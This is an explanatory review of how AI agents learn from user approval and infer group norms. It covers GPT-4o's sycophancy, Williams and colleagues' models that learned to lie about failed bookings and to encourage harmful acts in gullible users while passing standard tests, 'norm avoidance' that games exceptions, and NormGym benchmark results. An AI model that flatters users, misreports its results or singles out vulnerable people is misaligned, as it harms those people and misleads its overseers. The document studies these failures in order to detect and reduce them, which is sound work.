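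According to OpenAI, several changes that had each looked beneficial probably combined to cause the problem by weakening the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. One of these changes was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. This is OpenAI's early assessment, and the company did not publish an experiment that separated the causes.

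Before release, the update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check for flattery and went with the users' reactions. Because the user trial measured whether people liked the model, it couldn't detect a fault that they liked.

An agent can also change its answer merely because someone questions it. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that asking "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of models' answers, although the question contains no new information. If a carer double-checks a correct answer about Ruth's diet this way, the agent may replace it with a wrong one.

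### Finding the users who can be won over

The GPT-4o update flattered users in general. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model can also learn to treat some users worse than others. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

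In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error. Users couldn't see the tool, and they gave poor ratings when the model told them about the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another setting, users talked about harmful desires, such as taking drugs, and rewarded the model for encouraging them. It learned to do so within a few rounds of training.

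The researchers then changed the second setting so that only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement and the other 98% rewarded sound advice. The background descriptions of the 2% suggested that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage these users and advise everyone else properly. According to the researchers, this could happen even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour from user feedback.

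The experiment shows that ordinary training will teach a model to pick out users who reward harm, if such users exist and something in the conversation identifies them. A care-home resident with dementia, for example, might warmly thank a robot for agreeing that she has already taken her tablets when she hasn't. The experiment can't show how many real people would reward harm, because the researchers made up its users.

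Later evidence from real users supports this. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined feedback on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, and looked for conversations that could disempower users in ways they would regret. Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average, and a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies did not reliably discourage them. Such conversations were a small share of the total, and some of the approval may reflect a real wish to let someone else decide. The study shows that users reward this behaviour, but not that training on their ratings caused it.

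### What reduces the problem

The simplest remedy is to give approval less weight. In Han and colleagues' test, cutting the weight on hearts from 0.3 to 0.1 reduced the loss of helpfulness from 16% to 4%, but it also cut the gain in hearts by about two thirds. They suggest, but have not tested, rewarding hearts only when a reply is already helpful enough. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty on agreement that is just large enough to stop flattery rising above its level in the original model. The penalty does not remove the flattery that was already there, and it depends on recognising when a reply agrees with something false.

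Williams and colleagues tested two remedies that developers might try first. Adding standard safety examples did little to stop the harmful advice, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the model no longer lied but talked users out of their trips, which is harder to notice.

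A developer can also be more selective about which reactions count as approval. Kongsilp's shopping agent did 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts that a separate model classified as successes from the customer's reaction alone. The second version of that model misclassified polite farewells, such as "thank you so much for trying", as approval. In three of five runs, one to three of these errors were enough that the agent almost entirely stopped buying things after the first night.

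The next version first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict. On recorded reactions, the share of polite complaints and farewells that it classified as success fell from 15.8% to 1.0%. For two weeks, four of five runs then stayed close to an agent trained on true outcomes. But clear verdicts were rare, and by day 60 the average score had fallen to 14.7 out of 100, compared with 61.8 with true outcomes. Kongsilp doesn't know why the score fell, and all the customers were simulated.

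A system that looks for feedback in users' replies can't learn from them what the users didn't know. In the customer-service test, customers couldn't see whether the agent had changed their booking. They thanked it sincerely and the system interpreted their thanks correctly, but in 80% of the conversations it chose for the agent to learn from, the agent had failed.

### Asking after the consequences are known

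Users can often judge an answer better once they have acted on it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, use this in a method called *hindsight simulation*, which is meant to correct for misleading early ratings. They trained a shopping assistant that knew the features of three products, which simulated customers had to ask about. As the assistant trained on ratings given straight after the conversation, the customers became more satisfied, but their purchases suited them less and less. In one example, the assistant claimed that two televisions had the resolution the customer needed, when none of the three did.

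In hindsight simulation, a language model predicts what the customer would do next and how the purchase would turn out, and the rater sees this prediction before giving a rating. The prediction may be inaccurate, but exaggerating how good a television is doesn't make it perform better in the simulation, so the assistant has nothing to gain from raising false hopes.

Liang and colleagues tested the trained assistants with 200 people, who rated the service once after deciding and again after learning whether the product met their needs. The researchers scored usefulness as 0 if the person bought nothing, −1 if the product didn't meet the person's need, and otherwise as the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

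| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants received nearly the same immediate ratings, though one led people to worse decisions than buying nothing. The study covered only ten shopping scenarios with prewritten answers, and each product either had the required feature or didn't. Liang and colleagues say that longer chains of consequences will need more elaborate simulations.

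A simulator would already have to contain the house rule the robot is supposed to learn in order to simulate how residents would react when the robot crosses in front of the television. For an unfamiliar norm, the robot has to wait for real consequences and record them, as the agent with notes does in *ReLiveGym*.

### Signs to watch for

The main warning sign is approval that rises while independently checked quality stays level or falls. To see it, someone has to check a sample of the agent's work against a source other than the user's opinion, such as the booking system or the medication record. The sample should include conversations that ended in thanks. In Kongsilp's two-week shopping runs, agents with a higher share of failures among their lessons tended to end up worse (a correlation of −0.81 across 97 runs), although an agent that has already collapsed also produces more failures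 to learn from.

Ratings given a week later are another check, because a large drop from the immediate rating suggests the agent raised false hopes. Some signs are visible in the replies, such as a stock phrase becoming more common, follow-up questions disappearing, or the agent changing correct answers when someone asks "Are you sure?" Testers who say something feels off are worth listening to even when every measured score has improved.

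Standard tests may miss an agent that misleads only a few people. Williams and colleagues' models often scored no worse than before on tests of flattery and toxicity, and adding safety examples improved their scores without fixing their behaviour. If 2% of conversations are with people the agent has learned to mislead, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including none of them. A better test is to send the agent the same request several times, changing only what it knows about the person, and see whether its advice changes for anyone who seems easy to please.

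## Working out a group's norms from behaviour and sanctions

Cobot was an early program that learned from a whole community. It took part in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where users could reward or punish it for what it did. Isbell and colleagues reported in 2001 that 254 users had done so 3,171 times over five months. Cobot learned the preferences of some of these users.

But a norm is more than a set of individual preferences. If Ruth rewards the care-home robot for bringing her tea first and another resident, Bert, punishes it for doing so, the robot can model both of them correctly and still miss the rule that the residents who have lived there longest get their tea first. To learn that, it has to treat what many people do, say and object to as evidence of a shared rule.

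### A separate channel for what is acceptable

A teacher who knows the group's norms can give the agent two kinds of judgement instead of one. Alkoby, Rath and Stone (2019), in *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork*, extend TAMER, which predicts how much a person will approve of each action. In their version, STAR, the teacher has one button for how effective an action was and another for whether it was acceptable. The agent learns a model of each judgement. It picks the action it predicts will be most effective, checks whether the second model classifies it as acceptable, and moves on to the next best action if not.

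With this design, the robot may learn that crossing in front of the television is the most effective route and still never take it, but under action biasing the robot went back to crossing once the carer's influence faded.

Alkoby and colleagues tested STAR on a version of Tetris in which two agents take turns placing coloured blocks. Both want to clear rows, but each also likes some colours side by side and dislikes other pairings. The researchers tried a "global" code, under which a move is unacceptable if it lowers the agents' combined satisfaction with the board, and a "simple" code, under which a move is unacceptable if it harms the other agent at all. A move that raises the mover's satisfaction by 3 and lowers the other agent's by 1 is acceptable under the global code but not under the simple one.

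Agents that learned only from the effectiveness button cleared the most rows but made many unacceptable moves. Agents that learned only from the social button behaved best and cleared the fewest rows. Agents that received the two signals merged into one broke the code about as often as if they had received no social feedback. Agents that received the signals separately cleared close to the most rows possible without breaking the code, at least in the last three of ten games.

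This is good evidence for keeping the two judgements separate, although the feedback came from a program following a policy that a person had taught it. STAR also assumes that at least one acceptable action is always available and that all the teammates agree about what is acceptable, but Bert and Ruth might disagree.

### Inferring rules from what people do

A new member of staff learns a good deal just by watching. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that learn norms this way by testing explicit candidate rules. A prohibition names an action and the effect it must not have, such as moving onto a square with apples in someone else's territory. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, a cleaner who finds the river more than 30% polluted must clean it within 20 steps.

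The learner assumes that everyone else knows the same norms and mostly keeps them while pursuing their own interests. It starts with a prior probability for each candidate and updates it after every action it sees:

P(norm | action) ∝ P(action | norm) × P(norm)

Suppose the robot gives the norm "keep out of the area in front of the television" a prior probability of 0.1. It assumes that a person walking through the room will avoid the area with probability 0.95 if the norm exists and 0.5 if it doesn't. Each avoidance then multiplies the norm's odds by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. The odds start at 1 to 9, so after three avoidances they are 1.9³/9, or about 0.76 to 1.

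Then somebody crosses, and another resident scolds them. Crossings are rarer if the norm exists (a probability of 0.05 rather than 0.5), but each one is much more likely to be scolded. If residents scold 80% of crossings when there is a norm and 2% when there isn't, the probability of a scolded crossing is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 with the norm and 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 without it. A scolded crossing is four times as likely if the norm exists, so seeing one is evidence for the norm even though the crossing violates it.

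| What the robot has seen | Probability of the norm |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.10 |
| One person avoids the area | 0.17 |
| Three people avoid it | 0.43 |
| Three avoid it, then a fourth crosses and gets scolded | 0.75 |
| Three avoid it, then a fourth crosses and nobody reacts | 0.02 |

The last two rows show how much the reaction matters. An ignored crossing has probability 0.01 with the norm and 0.49 without it, which almost rules out the norm. That conclusion depends on the 80% figure being accurate and assumes that somebody saw the crossing.

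Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's own experiments left sanctions out. Their learner watched three experienced agents gather apples, clean a river and pay each other for work, and considered 68 possible norms. For each norm, it worked out how likely an action was by planning what an agent who wanted apples would do if that norm held. Within 300 steps it had learned most of the five norms in force, whereas earlier methods that learned by trial and error from sanctions needed millions of steps.

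But the learner also acquired norms that did not exist. By the end, it was at least 95% sure of 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it held with that confidence were real. For example, the cleaner kept the river fairly clean, so nobody ever moved about when it was more than 55% polluted, and the learner concluded that doing so was forbidden. It also learned overlapping versions of the same rule, because it judged each candidate norm as if no other norm existed. Once it believed that a threshold of 30% explained the behaviour, it should have needed less evidence to dismiss a threshold of 40%.

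The learner made the opposite mistake with farmers' obligation to pay their cleaner in apples, ending up only 40% confident that this norm existed. Farmers had to chase the cleaner to pay and often failed, and the learner could not tell failed attempts from not trying.

The learner could infer prohibitions because it knew what the others wanted, as with the carers who passed up a shortcut. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* suggests that behaviour is also more likely to follow a norm if it disadvantages the person and benefits others, or if everyone does it in much the same way. For example, waiting in line for ice cream on a hot day fits both descriptions, while eating it fits neither because people eat it however they like.

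### When members leave and join

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also tested whether norms outlast the individuals who first held them. They simulated six agents, two in each of three roles, and started with three that knew the norms. When an agent's lifespan ended, a newcomer with the same role but no knowledge of the norms replaced it. The simulation ran for three generations of replacements.

The prohibition on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Everyone had to obey it, so each newcomer had five others to learn from. But the group forgot all of the obligations, and even lifespans of 600 steps did not reliably preserve them, although a single learner had picked up most of them in 300 steps.

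One likely reason is that obligations belonged to roles, so a new cleaner had only the other cleaner to watch. Another is that the agents dealt with uncertainty by drawing a new set of norms to follow every ten steps, in proportion to how much they believed in each. An agent halfway to the river might draw a set without the cleaning rule and go back to eating apples, which gave newcomers even less to learn from. The second problem is specific to these agents, but the first could easily occur in a care home. If only the night carer checks the windows, and leaves before a replacement has seen it done, the replacement can't learn the duty by watching the other staff.

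In a final experiment, three agents with no established norms learned from each other by tentatively following rules that might exist. They converged on a shared set of rules, many of which served no purpose. The agents were built to favour complying with any norms they believed existed, so a coincidence that several of them noticed could become a rule.

### Learning from what people say

The night carer could also tell the replacement about the windows. Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, built a system that learns norms from English sentences and records how common a behaviour is separately from whether it is allowed. "People rarely eat on the bus" counts as evidence about how common eating is, while "You should not eat on the bus" counts as evidence that it is forbidden. The system can therefore represent something like cheating, which is common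 but forbidden. It would have trouble doing so under the definition by Malle and colleagues, which requires a norm to be both widely followed and widely demanded.

People often contradict each other about rules, and sometimes nobody has mentioned a rule at all, but a probability of 0.5 can describe either situation. Olson and Forbus therefore use Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence that lets a learner leave part of its belief uncommitted. Sarathy and colleagues had already applied the theory to norms in 2017, using questionnaire answers.

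Suppose the robot wants to know whether it may park by the window, and considers two answers, "allowed" and "forbidden". When a resident says that it is allowed, the robot commits 0.9 of its belief to "allowed" and leaves 0.1 uncommitted, because the resident could be wrong. These amounts are called *masses*. To combine two statements, it multiplies their masses, discards the contradictory combinations and rescales what remains:

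m(C) = Σ m₁(A) m₂(B) / (1 − K)

The sum covers all pairs of sets A and B whose shared answers are exactly those in C, and K is the total for pairs that share no answers.

If Ruth says "allowed" and Bert says "forbidden", the contradictory part is K = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. That leaves 0.09 for "allowed", 0.09 for "forbidden" and 0.01 uncommitted. Dividing each by their total, 0.19, gives 0.47, 0.47 and 0.05. The robot then reports two numbers for "allowed": the *belief*, which is the mass that directly supports it, and the *plausibility*, which is all the mass that does not contradict it.

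| What the robot has heard | Belief that parking is allowed | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 |
| Bert says it is forbidden | 0 | 0.10 |
| Ruth says it is allowed, Bert says it is forbidden | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Two people on each side | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When the gap is wide, the robot has too little evidence and should ask somebody. A narrow gap around 0.5 means that the people it has asked disagree. Asking a fifth person would break the tie without settling the disagreement, so the robot might do better to ask the residents to discuss it.

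The theory can also handle evidence that rules out only some answers. Olson and Forbus describe a child who sees someone throw peanut shells on the floor of a restaurant and notices that nobody minds. Throwing shells might be expected there or optional. The child can assign belief to both answers together without dividing it between them.

These calculations assume that the speakers are independent. If Ruth only repeats what Bert told her, the robot counts his opinion twice. Olson and Forbus also give every statement the same trust, so a bus driver's statement counts no more than a stranger's. Their records of who said what would, however, allow a system to weigh sources differently. Because the combination rule gives the same result whatever order the statements arrive in, last year's statements count as much as today's.

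The researchers tested the system on 100 sentences that stated norms and 135 that did not. It recognised all 100 and wrongly found a norm in four of the others. It then answered all 94 questions about what it had learned. The researchers had written or simplified many of the sentences, and they put the questions in forms the system was built to understand. The test therefore shows that the system can track evidence, but gives little indication of how it would cope with residents' ordinary speech.

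### Predicting what the group will punish

When nobody states the norms and the designer has no list of candidate norms, an agent can still learn which behaviour draws sanctions. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) gave each agent a neural network that classifies behaviour as approved or disapproved. The agents could "zap" one another with a beam, and they shared a record of every occasion when one agent had another within range. The record included what the first agent saw and whether it fired, and not firing counted as approval.

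If c is what the agent saw, z is 1 if it fired and 0 if it didn't, and Ψ(c) is the predicted probability of a zap, training reduces the average of

−z log Ψ(c) − (1 − z) log(1 − Ψ(c))

If agents zapped someone in seven of ten indistinguishable situations, the classifier's best prediction is 0.7. Any prediction of at least 0.5 counts as disapproval. An agent then receives a small bonus for zapping behaviour that its classifier labels as disapproved, and a penalty for zapping anything else. It learns to comply because being zapped lowers its reward, not because complying is rewarded directly.

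In the living room, if residents object to only three crossings in ten, the classifier predicts 0.3. This is below the 0.5 cut-off, so it classifies crossing as approved even if everyone thinks it rude. Many real norms are enforced even less often.

In one test game, agents plant and eat berries of three colours. The more of the field one colour covers, the faster that colour grows, so everyone benefits from agreeing on a single colour. Half the agents prefer red berries and half prefer green, and all would rather eat than plant. With the classifiers, the leading colour covered more than half the field on average and the group earned more. The total number of zaps hardly changed, so the improvement must have come from a change in whom the agents zapped.

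The classifiers amplified whatever pattern of punishment first arose by chance. In some runs the agents happened to start planting blue and punishing those who didn't, and the group settled on blue berries, which none of them preferred. An agent that learns from sanctions cannot tell whether a norm is good, and this becomes a more serious problem when it must decide which changes to accept.

The agents also had selfish reasons to zap each other. An agent could freeze a competitor for 25 steps and take the berry the competitor was heading for, and this was recorded as disapproval like any other zap. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that the classifiers first learned something as simple as "zap an agent that might compete with you for a berry". Similarly, if Bert snaps at anyone who reaches for the last biscuit, he may be enforcing a rule about sharing or may just want the biscuit.

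Two more experiments used a game in which agents had to agree on which kind of pollution to clean up. Agents that learned only from the sanctions they saw themselves did better than agents without classifiers but worse than agents with the public record. A care-home robot would also have to learn only from the sanctions it saw, because no database records every sign of disapproval in the building.

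In the other experiment, the classifiers kept learning throughout, and the group's earnings rose quickly and then fell. The researchers had avoided this in the main experiments by freezing the classifiers after 50 million steps, but they could not establish why freezing was necessary. One possibility is that once everybody obeys, the classifier gets no more examples of violations and forgets what to disapprove of, so the old behaviour returns. Freezing prevents this forgetting, but it also stops the classifier from learning that the group's norms have changed.

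### How a pointless rule can help

Violations disappear as people learn to comply, so members of a group with few rules may get little practice at enforcing them. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examined what happens when a group adds a rule with no benefit of its own.

Eight agents at a time, drawn from a population of twelve, gathered berries worth 4 points each. Berries of one colour were poisonous, and a hundred steps after eating one, an agent got only 1 point for each further berry. By then it had eaten many other berries, so the harmful one was very hard to identify.

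The researchers compared three sets of rules. In the first, nothing was forbidden. In the second, eating the poisonous berry was taboo, and the other agents saw any agent that ate one change colour. In the third, a harmless berry was taboo as well. An agent gained 15 points for zapping an offender and lost 20 for zapping anyone else. The target lost 35 points in either case.

The agents learned to avoid the poisonous berry only when eating it was taboo, because punishment then followed soon after they ate it. Each justified punishment lowered the group's total score by 20 points, but the group still scored higher with the taboo than without it.

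Adding the harmless taboo helped further for a while. When the researchers divided training into ten periods, the group with both taboos earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth, and the differences in the fourth and fifth remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Köster and colleagues' explanation is that agents use the same skill to chase and zap an offender whichever rule was broken, but must learn to recognise and avoid each taboo berry separately. With two taboos, agents broke the rules more often early on and so got more practice at punishing. Once punishment was quick and reliable, agents learned to avoid the poisonous berry sooner.

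To check this, the researchers placed trained agents in an otherwise empty room with one object. Agents from the two-taboo groups were quicker to zap an offender and more reluctant to approach the poisonous berry. Among the 15 populations with only the useful taboo, those that punished more early in training tended to spend less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79). The correlation was weaker in the two-taboo populations (−0.39) and could have been due to chance.

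The experiment shows that agents need practice at enforcing rules, at least if they start out knowing nothing, and that arbitrary rules can provide that practice. It does not show agents working out what a group forbids, because the environment set which berries were taboo, marked every offender and rewarded agents for punishing them.

Arbitrary rules may also help an observer who already knows how to enforce them. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, describes a simulation from 2019 in which such rules gave members more chances to see whether their group still punished violations. If the rules took little enough effort to follow, groups with them coped better when confidence in enforcement was shaken. The care-home robot might go years without seeing anyone mistreat a resident,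 but it could learn within a week whether people there correct each other by watching what happens when someone takes the wrong chair.

### Rules that can be argued about

A classifier can predict that residents will object without identifying which rule is at stake or why an exception applies. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* points out that an agent that learns only how to behave cannot recognise when two norms conflict. Formal methods represent norms explicitly. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, combines these methods with reinforcement learning. The agent (Pinocchio) pursues rewards, and a set of programmed advisers (Jiminy Cricket) acts as its conscience.

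Each adviser represents a stakeholder, such as a taxi company or the police. It holds rules that turn facts into arguments, and a record of which arguments defeat which others. Suppose an autonomous taxi stops on the road to pick up a customer, which is normally forbidden. The company's adviser argues for an exception because the vehicle is a taxi. The police adviser replies that a nearby car park has free spaces, which defeats this argument. The prohibition therefore stands, and the system records a violation.

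The agent learns one estimate of future reward and another of future violations. It first keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, and then chooses the one with the highest expected reward. Alcaraz gives these values for a taxi approaching a customer in a 50 km/h zone:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive to the car park at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
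| Drive there at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive there at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives to the car park at 50 km/h, and would do so even if stopping on the road earned a reward of 10,000. If a violation instead carried a fixed penalty, as in *NormGym*, a large enough reward would always outweigh the penalty. STAR's filter, much like the taxi's method, prevents any reward from justifying a violation.

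A strict ordering can be awkward when estimates are uncertain, because even a 1% risk of a minor violation would outweigh any benefit. Alcaraz therefore offers a version with a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.3, an agent may choose an action with 0.2 expected violations and a reward of 15 over a fully compliant action with a reward of 10. A designer has to choose the tolerance, which requires some of the judgement that the strict ordering avoided.

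In a simulated town with 100 squares, the taxi quickly learned to avoid violations and earned close to the maximum reward. After training, the taxi's owner can remove the advisers, which may contain confidential information. If there is an accident, the owner can reconnect them to find out which arguments applied.

This makes decisions easier to explain, but someone has to supply the norms. Alcaraz developed an algorithm that learns exceptions to a norm from records of behaviour, though it needs the norm itself as input. A robot new to the care home could use it to learn when people may cross in front of the television, but only after learning from another source that they normally shouldn't.

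An agent can also exploit explicit exceptions, a problem Alcaraz calls *norm avoidance*. If the robot may cross in front of the television when the tea is about to go cold, it could wait in the kitchen until that exception applies. It would commit no recorded violation, but it would still block the residents' view and bring them cold tea.

### Who objects, and why

These methods make very different assumptions about where disapproval comes from.

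| Method | Whose reactions count | What the method assumes | What could mislead it |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR | One teacher's | The teacher speaks for the whole group | A carer who enforces a personal dislike |
| Bayesian rule induction | Nobody's, in the published tests | Everyone knows the norms and mostly keeps them | A detour that people take for comfort |
| Evidence theory | Those of anyone who states a rule | Speakers are independent and equally trustworthy | Several people repeating one rumour |
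| Sanction classifier | Everyone's, from a public record | A sanction shows group disapproval, and restraint shows approval | A quarrel over a biscuit, or polite silence |
| Argument-based advisers | Those of the modelled stakeholders | The norms and the relevant arguments are already known | A group that nobody thought to model |

A person who objects to a crossing may be defending the group's norm or their own view of the screen. Suppose the robot gives the norm a probability of 0.43, as it did after three avoidances, and then crosses in front of the television itself. It can learn about the norm only from the residents' reactions, not from its own crossing. A resident whose view it blocks might complain 90% of the time if there is a norm and 60% of the time if there isn't, so a complaint from them raises the probability only to 0.53. A resident doing a crossword in the corner has nothing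 to gain by speaking up, and might complain 30% of the time if there is a norm and 2% if there isn't. A complaint from this resident instead would raise the probability from 0.43 to 0.92.

These percentages would differ from one home to the next, because groups also have rules about how to enforce their rules. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* calls these *metanorms* and notes that they vary substantially across societies. A robot that learned in a home where residents freely correct each other would misjudge one where they leave all criticism to the staff, because silence from the resident with the crossword would give it almost no information there.

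## Testing whether an agent can pick up unfamiliar norms

Suppose the care-home robot goes behind the armchairs on its first trip across the living room. It may have learned to do this from the residents' reactions, or its language model may already have learned from training text that people dislike having the television blocked. The robot would behave the same way in both cases. The difference would show only when it serves tea, because it can't have learned this home's serving order from training text.

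### What a fair test needs

A test of learning therefore needs norms that the model can't know from its training. Silly rules are useful because researchers can invent them. Wynn and colleagues used 48 rules, one of which was to write "brimble" instead of "because". Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki (2026) wanted more natural norms for *LoSoNA*, such as answering bad news in a group chat without offering comfort. They discarded any chat in which a standard model followed the norm without having seen the group follow it.

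The test should also make breaking the norm the easiest way to complete the task. Otherwise the agent may comply by accident. Li and colleagues arranged the entrances and goals in their test, *NormGym*, for this purpose. For instance, if nobody may leave by the bottom door, the newcomer first has to sit near that door. A planning program that always took the shortest route completed every task and broke the norm in every episode.

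Finally, the test has to score the task and compliance together, because an agent can obey most prohibitions by standing still. Li and colleagues saw this when they trained simple reinforcement learners in the same environment. One of them completed every task in its training layout when there were no penalties. When collisions and violations were penalized, its task score fell to 10.7%, and it did nothing but wait in about a fifth of its test episodes. Their main measure is therefore *joint success*, the share of episodes in which an agent completes the whole task without a violation.

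### A café with a hidden rule

*NormGym* puts a newcomer into a simulated café, drawn as a grid, with five to nine other agents controlled by simple programs. The newcomer must reach a destination, such as the counter or a seat, and then leave. During the learning period, one of the other agents ignores the café's norm and the rest follow it, so the newcomer can watch both violations and good behaviour. An agent that breaks the norm gets a red cross, which everyone can see for one step. The newcomer earns 10 points for each of its two goals and loses 20 for each violation, so one violation cancels the reward for the whole task.

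The 50 norms belong to four families:

| Family | Norms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave by the left door; agents may sit only at the top left |
| Procedure | 11 | Agents may move only on even-numbered turns; they must visit a marked zone before sitting down |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue at the counter must bend to the left, or zigzag |
| Allocation | 11 | Each social group has its own door; at most two agents may be in a zone |

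The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café. At each step, the model picks a move and writes down what it believes the norm is and how confident it is. It then uses its final belief in six new episodes, three in the café and three in an unfamiliar building such as a bank or a library. It can't revise the belief during these episodes.

| Joint success (%) | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms, café | All norms, new building |
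|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 88.7 |
| Best human result per norm | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 88.0 | 88.0 |

The family columns give results for the café. Four smaller open models scored between 0 and 3.3% there.

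The large models had little trouble with the tasks themselves, and Claude Opus 5, for example, had a task score of 95.7%. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm more than doubled its joint success, so it could follow most of the norms, and its main difficulty was finding out what they were. The models applied what they did learn fairly well in new buildings.

The human figure shows that people can learn these norms, but it exaggerates how well an ordinary person would do, because Li and colleagues counted only the best of about four attempts at each norm. Fifty people tried two norms each from a set of 25. Each model had one learning period per norm. The three café episodes for a norm start from the same belief, so they tend to succeed or fail together. As a result, a score such as 55.3% has a margin of error of up to about 14 points. Claude Opus 5's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore be chance,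 but its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is too large to be chance. There appear to be no *NormGym* scores yet for newer models.

The instructions also help the newcomer by telling it that the group has a norm and that its goal is to infer it. Without that hint, a care-home robot might not look for a norm. Winiarek and colleagues measured how much such a hint matters, using 38 group chats in which a model had to write the next message. Claude Fable 5 followed the group's norm in 47.4% of the chats with no hint, and in 81.6% when the prompt mentioned that a repeated pattern or norm might be relevant. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 36.8% to 84.2%, although an earlier Gemini model had screened the chats, which probably lowered its score without the hint. The hint made little difference to GPT-5.5, and the average across eight models rose only from 33.2% to 46.1%.

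### Learning from one's own mistakes

Li and colleagues tracked the models' beliefs over the 200 steps. The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly over the first 50 steps but barely improved after that, even though the models kept breaking the norm and being penalized. Their beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after they saw another agent get a red cross, and hardly at all after they watched others behave acceptably. Human participants said they learned mainly from watching others, or equally from watching others and from their own experience.

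In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must not move within six squares of a member of another social group. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 such moves, and none received a red cross. Every violation in *NormGym* receives a red cross, so the first of those moves already disproved the rule. The model did not drop the rule until step 96, when it received a penalty itself.

The design of the test may explain part of this difference. The model's memory holds its last ten steps, with everyone's positions, and up to five earlier steps on which it received a penalty, but it doesn't record other agents' penalties. These appear as red crosses in the picture for one step, and after that the model has a record of them only if it mentioned them in its notes. The missing records can hardly explain the case of the 173 moves, which came at about three per step and so kept providing new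 evidence against the false rule. But recording everyone's penalties in the same way would show how much of the general pattern is due to the models.

The models also inferred rules that did not exist, as the Bayesian rule induction learner had. Of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's final beliefs, 43% were invented and another 29% repeated the task instructions. In one café it correctly described a queue that bent to the left, but also invented an exit route and several areas to keep out of. These measurements depend on GPT-5.6 Sol, which graded every model's beliefs, including its own. Thirty people checked 300 of its accuracy ratings and agreed with about 70%, though they saw each rating and the reasons for it before judging it.

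### Copying the rule and everything else

An agent can also comply by copying everything the group's members do, without identifying which behaviour the group enforces. In Wynn and colleagues' test, the newcomer is a small language model that answers difficult exam questions. Two other models share their reasoning with it only if its message follows their hidden rule. Otherwise they reply "No response", and the newcomer has to infer what it did wrong.

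The newcomer could not learn the rules from a record of the last ten debates, even when a leading model wrote its messages. It did much better with an added component that looked for a norm and edited its draft messages to fit, but results varied widely between models and kinds of rule. The researchers then gave the group some harmless habits. In one case the group enforced only the use of a particular symbol, but its members also used a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". The newcomer described all four as required.

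The models kept copying harmless habits even when Wynn and colleagues penalised unnecessary copying, and the models that followed the real norm best also did the most unnecessary copying. Without a penalty, copying a harmless habit can be sensible, since it has little downside and the habit might turn out to be the rule.

Li and colleagues found less of this. They took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model kept its perfect score on six norms but did worse on the two that forbade using a door. In one of those two cases, it interpreted the pauses as a rule about queueing and giving way. But the model had already mastered these norms, and a red cross distinguishes a rule from a habit far more clearly than "No response" does.

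### Practice that did not transfer

Li and colleagues tried to train a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to pick up unfamiliar norms. They trained it on 33 norms and tested it on 17 others from the same families, so it couldn't succeed by memorising the answers.

| Exercise | Accuracy on the exercise, before and after | Joint success with new norms |
|---|---|---|
| No training | | 0.0% |
| Picking the norm from a list | 16.6% → 47.0% | 3.9% |
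| Choosing a permitted move | 26.0% → 55.7% | 2.0% |
| Judging whether another agent's move breaks the norm | 53.4% → 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Choosing moves and judging others' moves | 39.7% → 70.2% | 13.7% |

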